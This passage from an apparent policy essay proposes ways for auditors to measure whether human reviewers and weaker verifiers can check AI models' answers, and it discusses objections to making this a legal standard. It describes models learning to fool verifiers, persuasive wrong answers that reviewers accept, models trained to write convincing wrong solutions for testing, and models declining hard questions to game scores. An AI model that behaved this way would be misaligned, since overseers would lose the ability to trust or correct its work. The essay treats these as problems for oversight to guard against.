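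The state laws also face political opposition. Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong objections to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No known term concerns legibility, but outside auditors could still be useful if the companies asked them to measure it.

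### How to audit checkability

An auditor would first need a set of tasks that all the developers accept as fair but haven't seen. The tasks should have known answers, resemble the work that customers buy, and be hard enough that the models sometimes fail. A model that is 95% accurate would have to attempt about 8,000 tasks to produce 400 natural mistakes, while one that is 80% accurate would need only 2,000.

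The auditor would then give every model's answers to the same verifier, with the same instructions and acceptance threshold. Otherwise, one developer might score better only because its verifier was more lenient. The verifier should be weaker than the models it judges and, ideally, come from a different family, since Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a prover can anticipate the mistakes of a similar model. As models improve, they will learn to fool an old verifier, so the auditor would have to replace it from time to time and retest some older models to keep scores comparable across years.

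To test soundness, the auditor would also need deliberately misleading answers. It could have specialists alter one step in each of several hundred correct solutions. It could also instruct or train a version of each model to write convincing wrong solutions, using the same amount of computing power for every developer. Altering solutions takes only ordinary access to the model, but training a model to deceive would usually require the developer's help.

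Finally, qualified people would have to judge a sample of answers, since a verifier's approval doesn't guarantee that people can check the work. Spending 20 minutes on each of 400 right and 400 wrong answers would take reviewers about 267 hours, or \$27,000 at \$100 an hour. If they accept 10% of the wrong answers, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Checking research mathematics would cost far more, because a specialist may need days to judge one proof.

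The auditor should also report the share of all tasks on which each model gives a correct answer that reviewers accept. Without this figure, a developer could improve its results by having the model decline difficult questions. The auditor could conduct much of the audit through ordinary customer accounts, which would make it harder for the developer to supply a specially prepared model.

An auditor would have to test the chain of thought separately and would need the raw reasoning, which ordinary accounts may not show.

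### Objections to a legal standard

A fixed standard might reward answers that only look clear. If auditors rated how well answers were written, developers would train their models to write tidy prose, even when it hid mistakes. Counting the mistakes that reviewers accept makes this harder, because it would expose a model like the persuasive one in the earlier example, whose reviewers accepted 70% of its wrong answers. A developer could still train its model for the audit, using similar tasks and verifiers. Keeping the tasks secret and changing the verifiers would limit this but not eliminate it, so regulators should also look for accepted mistakes that customers discover later.

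The objection is stronger for chains of thought, because a law that demanded readable reasoning would push developers to reward it directly. A safer rule would require developers to give evaluators access and to disclose how they trained the reasoning, as the EU code partly does.

Costs would also weigh more heavily on small developers. The \$27,000 human review is trivial for a developer with \$500 million in revenue, but it is more than 1% of revenue for one with \$2 million. A large developer can also spread the cost of training verifiers over more customers. Illinois deals with this by exempting smaller companies from its audit, and the EU code lets them submit less detailed reports. But a revenue threshold may also exempt a well-funded newcomer with a very capable model and few sales. Public funding for a shared task set and verifier would reduce the burden without exempting such a developer.

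A third worry is that developers elsewhere could ignore the rules and take customers from those that obey them. The EU's AI Act, however, also applies to foreign companies that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. A developer could avoid a strict EU rule by staying out of that market, but it would lose sales there. It could still compete elsewhere with developers that follow the rule. If those developers could provide checkable answers through a translator or a separate setting, they could offer them in the EU and the cheaper version elsewhere.

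Liability law is harder to apply to the developers of models that anyone can download. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the original developer may owe nothing when such a model causes harm. But a company that builds the model into a commercial product can be liable for harm the product causes. That company would have a reason to choose a model whose mistakes its staff can catch, even if the developer had no such reason to build one.
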